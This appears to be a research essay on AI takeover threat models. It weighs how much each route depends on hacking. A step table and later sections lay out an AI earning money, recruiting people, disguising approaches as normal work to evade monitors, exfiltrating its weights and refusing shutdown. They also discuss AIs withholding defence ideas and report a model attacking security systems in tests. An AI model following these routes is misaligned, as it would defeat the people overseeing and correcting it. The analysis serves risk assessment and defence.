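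The researcher Tom Davidson questioned whether AIs could withhold ideas for defences without being detected. A company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop withholding ideas. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

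Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what a missing idea meant. A company and its AI could fund many impressive safety projects but leave out the few that would stop a takeover, and no one could prove bad intent. He conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

They also disagreed about how far behind a loyal AI could safely be. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because a takeover would take years and so would building physical defences. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a loyal AI, but he expected making an AI loyal to set a company back by more than three months.

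The reply to Buterin is strongest for defences that people cannot check. Engineers can measure whether a filter cleans the air, and factories already make good filters without advanced AI, so a government that installed them early would not have to trust any AI's design. A personal AI adviser is much harder to check, and in AI 2027 nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Buterin's case is therefore stronger for defences against disease than for defences against persuasion. His defences would also do little against an AI that never attacked and that people kept running because they could not manage without it.

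### From earnings to a protected site

The table combines the routes into one path, in which an AI earns money, recruits allies and ends up in a headquarters that people cannot easily close.

| Step | Role of hacking | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does profitable work, so its developer runs more copies | Absent | The developer can retrain it or limit its use |
| A company that follows the AI's advice keeps part of the profits | Absent | Banks and registries can ask who controls the company |
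| The AI recruits people to rent servers and buy land | Helpful for hiding messages from the developer | Recruits can talk, and monitors can flag the messages |
| A copy of the AI's weights reaches the new servers | Quietly assumed, unless a person copies or publishes the weights | The developer can require several people to approve access |
| The site buys more chips, robots and a factory | Absent | Sellers can check their customers, and officials can inspect the site |
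| A government comes to rely on the site for taxes and services | Absent | The government can keep other suppliers in business |
| The AI refuses an order to shut down | Absent if it already operates the weapons that protect it, quietly assumed if it must seize them | Forces outside its control can cut the power or attack |

The hardest step to complete without hacking is getting the weights to the new servers. Money and ordinary recruits are not enough, because few people have access to the weights. People can also intervene most easily at this step, because the developer only has to guard a few systems and watch a small number of staff.

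If the AI does get a copy out, it gains time as well as computing power. A copy at the headquarters would keep running after the developer replaced the model, so the AI would no longer have to finish its plan before its successor arrived. It could spend years on the later steps, which involve lawful purchases and ordinary politics.

Recruiting people in the first place may also be hard. While the AI runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can read its messages. Without hacking the monitoring, the AI would have to make its approaches look like normal work, such as advising a customer to expand a data centre. That might be enough to get the land and the servers, but asking an engineer to steal the weights would be hard to pass off as normal work.

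An AI could avoid the problem by staying on its developer's computers, like Agent-4 in AI 2027. It could then take over without any hacking if the monitoring was weak or if the AI had lawfully written the monitoring software itself. But the developer could still switch it off. Until the AI controlled enough weapons to prevent that, it would have to avoid giving the developer or the government a strong enough reason to shut it down, however much some of their staff distrusted it.

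## Which takeover arguments weaken if hacking proves hard?

If hacking became hard, an AI would lose its most direct way to copy itself out of its developer's computers. It could still earn money, win supporters and accept authority that people offered it. Some arguments for expecting a takeover would therefore weaken much more than others. The answer also depends on what "hard" means, which could be any of three things:

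- Secure systems: the most important computers, such as those of AI developers, cloud companies, banks, power companies and armies, have so few flaws that even the most capable attacker cannot break in.
- Matched defence: flaws remain, but defenders have AI about as good as the attackers' and stop most attacks.
- Brief intrusions: attackers often get in, but defenders soon throw them out and restore the system from a clean copy.

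These are all suppositions about the future. In late 2026, hacking is becoming easier for AI.

### What AI systems can break into now

Britain's AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and had also finished a second range, which also had nobody defending it.

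OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer just by having the computer's browser open a file.

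OpenAI was judging its own model, but AISI's next test, Zero Energy, supports the judgement. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research and, unlike earlier simulated networks, has no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

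Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and one of Windows' defences against password theft was off. A mistake in a router let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

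Zero Energy shows that a network can have strong protections and still not be secure against the best AI. It is much weaker evidence about matched defence or brief intrusions, because nobody was there to respond. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but detection would help only if they reacted in time. He also expects models with published weights to have similar abilities during 2027. A misaligned model with published weights would not need to escape from its developer.

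Criminals and spies can cause trouble without Astra's abilities. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains, but AI let them work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

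### Could AI make defenders stronger?

AI also helps defenders. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its web browser, Firefox, and then fixed them. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) expects such searches to become a normal part of writing software, which would eventually give defenders the advantage. But he expects the next few years to be more dangerous, because exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it and many systems never receive updates.

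In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) also thinks defenders will win in the end. A developer can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, so an attacker with equally good AI should find little left to exploit. Buterin expects some flaws to remain, because people will keep accepting them in software that isn't important for security and because human intentions are hard to describe precisely. He thinks neither reason applies to breaking into the systems that keep people alive.

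The second exception does apply to some of the software that controls an AI. A monitoring program has to recognise harmful behaviour, and nobody can describe all harmful behaviour in advance. Even if engineers made the program impossible to break into, it could still miss a harmful plan that looked like ordinary work.

Buterin makes a good argument against assuming that superintelligent AI will break into everything. If 100 million superintelligent copies could not write secure code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than people fear. But the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to, which is the same objection Kokotajlo and others made to Buterin's other defences.

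Defenders also need access to good AI before attackers do. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected companies so they could fix their software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Defenders therefore had less of a head start than they expected. But a small gap between leading models makes it less likely that one misaligned AI could outclass everyone else's defences.

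The benefits may not reach the organisations that need them most. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can choose among many weak targets, while each defender has to protect its own untidy collection of software. Small organisations and local governments may lack the tools and staff. Many energy companies also depend on old systems not designed to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

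People also don't automatically build a defence once it becomes possible. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post on Buterin, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why, before cases of chatbots encouraging delusions appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. His example is a fair warning against assuming that defenders will prepare in time, though it isn't about computer security.

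A leading AI developer could probably secure its most important computers long before every water company did the same. Even that would make it harder for an AI to escape, since the developer holds the weights the AI would need to copy.

### How far each argument weakens

The table gives a judgement of how much each argument would weaken. It assumes that the AI's other abilities stay the same.

| Argument | Secure systems | Matched defence | Brief intrusions | Main reason |
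|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small hidden AI takes over quickly | A lot | A lot, unless it is far ahead | Somewhat | Without hacking, it needs people's help, which takes time |
| Copies survive on stolen computers | A lot | Somewhat | A lot | Copies need computers they can keep using |
| One AI disables its rivals | A lot | A lot, if rivals are close behind | Somewhat | Rivals can recover, but may lose valuable time |
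| AI seizes weapons or infrastructure | A lot | Somewhat | A little for sabotage, a lot for lasting control | A short intrusion can do permanent damage |
| AI takes over before wide deployment | A lot, unless it writes or guards its own controls | Somewhat | Somewhat | It has had little chance to gain money, allies or authority |
| AI recruits people | A little | A little | A little | Most methods work through conversation or pay |
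| AI earns and owns wealth | A little | A little | A little | It can sell useful work |
| People delegate authority to AI | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | The AI already has permission |
| People lose influence without any AI planning it | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | No AI is trying to seize anything |

**A quick takeover by a hidden AI.** *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, distinguishes a takeover by AI already built into many systems from a sudden "blitz" before deployment, which would exploit existing flaws. If the important systems had no such flaws, a hidden AI with no income or supporters would first have to gain some, and the takeover would no longer be quick. Relying on defenders' AI to match the attacker's would protect people less if the attacking AI had just improved enormously, because the defenders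 might still be using last month's model.

Brief intrusions could still be useful to an AI. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment, but defenders can't take back information an intruder has already read. If an AI copied its weights to a rented server during a two-hour break-in, removing it from the first system would not delete the copy.

**Survival on stolen computers.** To keep running on stolen computers, an AI would need access for much longer than two hours, so the owners would have time to notice someone else using their processors. If defenders kept removing the AI, it would have to keep moving or find a company willing to rent it servers. Matched defence would weaken this argument less, because the AI could look for the owners with the worst security. A smaller model could run on more kinds of computer, so it would have more places to hide.

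An AI might disable a rival by breaking into another developer's computers and spoiling the training of a competing model. The developer could restore a clean copy and start again, but it might lose several weeks, which could matter if AI was improving very quickly. If hacking proves hard, this argument weakens but does not disappear, because an AI could also remove rivals by ordinary commercial means.

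**Weapons and infrastructure.** If hacking proves so hard that an AI could manage only brief intrusions, the argument that it could hold territory by hacking weakens much more than the argument that it could threaten people. An intruder who controlled a power station for ten minutes might ruin equipment that took months to replace, and one who controlled a missile for ten minutes might fire it. But an AI that could only cause such damage would not be governing anyone, and it might destroy the electricity supply it depended on.

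Secure systems would prevent both kinds of attack, but they would not stop an AI that already had permission to operate the equipment. Better security against intruders would make it more important for armies and power companies to choose carefully which AIs they give that permission.

**Takeover before wide deployment.** Hacking matters most while an AI is still inside its developer's company. Shulman's argument that an AI must first defeat the software that trains and monitors it is strongest at this stage, when the AI has few customers to win over and doesn't control an army. If its controls were secure, it would probably have to persuade an employee to help it or wait for the company to release it.

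Secure software would not help if the AI had written its own controls or if copies of it guarded them. Using an equally capable AI for defence would also fail if that AI wanted the attack to succeed.

**Recruitment.** An AI that could not hack would find it harder to steal material for blackmail or to hide its messages from its developer. It could still hire people, deceive them or make them promises. Recruits might even become more valuable, because attackers who ran out of software flaws would have more reason to concentrate on people who already had access. According to ITPro, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four ways, including phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving access, and the misuse of valid accounts.

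A system is secure only if it resists such tricks. Passkeys help because an employee cannot read one out over the phone, as they could a password. But passkeys would not stop an engineer who has permission to copy the weights and has decided to help the AI.

An AI that was good at finding software flaws could earn money by helping companies fix them. Schneier expects such an AI to also be good at finding loopholes in tax law and other regulations. Companies can often fix software within days, but governments usually take years to change a tax law, and the people who benefit from a loophole lobby to keep it. A company run by an AI could save a lot of money by using loopholes, without breaking into anything, although it would probably need lawyers to check which ones worked.

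**Delegation and unplanned disempowerment.** Security against intruders does not limit an AI that people have authorised to run their company. Better security could slightly reduce delegation if an AI had been gaining trust by protecting people from hackers, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every computer were perfectly secure.

### Could secure software make people too trusting?

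A power company might let AI forecast demand but not operate the grid, mainly because its managers worry that hackers could hijack the AI. If secure software removed that danger, the managers might let the AI operate the grid, even though they had learned nothing new about its goals.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI wider permissions in high-stakes work. They think society could reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. Fear of hackers is one of the things slowing this process, so removing that fear could speed it up.

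Good results on security tests could have a similar effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems to avoid doing the work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a real improvement in the behaviour tested, but an AI that expected to gain more by waiting would also leave the security systems alone. A customer who gave Astra more authority because of this result would be assuming that it would not misuse that authority, which the test did not measure.

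Better security would also protect people from threats other than outside hackers. Reliable records would let people check what an AI had done, and a reliable off switch would let them shut it down. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI only the permissions its task requires, which would limit a misaligned AI even if it never tried to exceed them. The overall effect would depend on whether companies kept such limits once they stopped worrying about intruders. Relaxing them would save companies money, so governments might have to require them in places such as power stations.

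### How much risk would remain?

Suppose the total chance of an AI takeover is 12%, and each possible takeover belongs to one of three groups:

- In 6 of the 12 percentage points, the AI needs hacking and has no substitute.
- In 3 points, it would normally hack, but could use a substitute such as a human ally half the time.
- In 3 points, it never hacks at all.

If hacking became impossible, the first group would contribute nothing to the risk, the second would contribute 1.5 percentage points and the third would still contribute 3. The total would be 4.5%, less than half of the original risk.

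These numbers are invented, and other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Needs hacking | Might use a substitute | Never hacks | How often the substitute works | Risk without hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 3 points | 3 points | 50% | 4.5% |
| 6 points | 3 points | 3 points | 90% | 5.7% |
| 9 points | 2 points | 1 point | 50% | 2% |
| 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | 50% | 8% |

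The total is 12% in every row, but the remaining risk is four times as large in the last row as in the third. Nobody has measured these shares. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, there is no accepted estimate of the total, or agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Stix and colleagues reviewed many published scenarios for loss of control but deliberately gave no probabilities for them. Counting the scenarios that mention hacking would not help much, because a scenario can mention hacking without requiring it.

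The calculation also assumes that hacking becomes impossible. Suppose instead that matched defence stops half of the attacks. With the original shares, the cases that need hacking fall from 6 points to 3. Among the 3 points with a possible substitute, hacking still works in 1.5, and the substitute works in half of the others, which adds 0.75. The 3 points that never involve hacking stay the same. The total risk therefore falls from 12% to 8.25%, a reduction of less than a third.

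Greater trust in AI could cancel some of the benefit. If perfectly secure software led people to delegate so quickly that the risk of takeover without hacking doubled from 3 points to 6, the total would be 7.5% instead of 4.5%, still below the original 12%. Secure software would make people less safe overall only if the risk without hacking rose above 10.5 points, three and a half times its original size, which seems unlikely with these shares. In the last row of the table, however, that risk would only have to rise from 6 points to above 10.

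### Warning time and the defences that would matter

A takeover by hacking could spread before officials had time to meet. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, The Korea Times reported. By contrast, earning a fortune or becoming indispensable to a government would normally take an AI years and involve thousands of people, any of whom might notice something wrong.

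More warning time helps only if people act on what they discover. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone discovers good evidence of an AI's plan. Over five years, the chance of at least one discovery is 84%. But if the authorities act on only one discovery in ten, the chance that they act in that time is about 16%.

Hacking is more likely to provoke a response than a ministry gradually letting an AI make more of its decisions, because only hacking is plainly an attack. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced on 27 November 2026 that some of its online services were not working, and later confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. By 30 November, the prime minister had ordered an urgent investigation and a review of security across government, according to IBTimes UK. A planned British law would also require operators of essential services to report serious attacks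 within 24 hours.

The slower routes could also speed up in an emergency, as they do in AI 2027. People who expected decades of warning could get far less, even if no AI hacked anything.

If hacking became hard, defenders could spend less effort on finding software flaws and more on the people and companies an AI might use. That work depends on many people doing their jobs properly for years, whereas a software company can fix a flaw for millions of users with one update.

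Some preparations would help whether or not an AI had hacked its way in. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. His advice concerns cyberattacks, but a hospital that had practised working without its main AI could also keep running if it switched off an AI that it had installed itself and no longer trusted. The practice would cost money every year, and it would be hardest to justify while the AI was working well.
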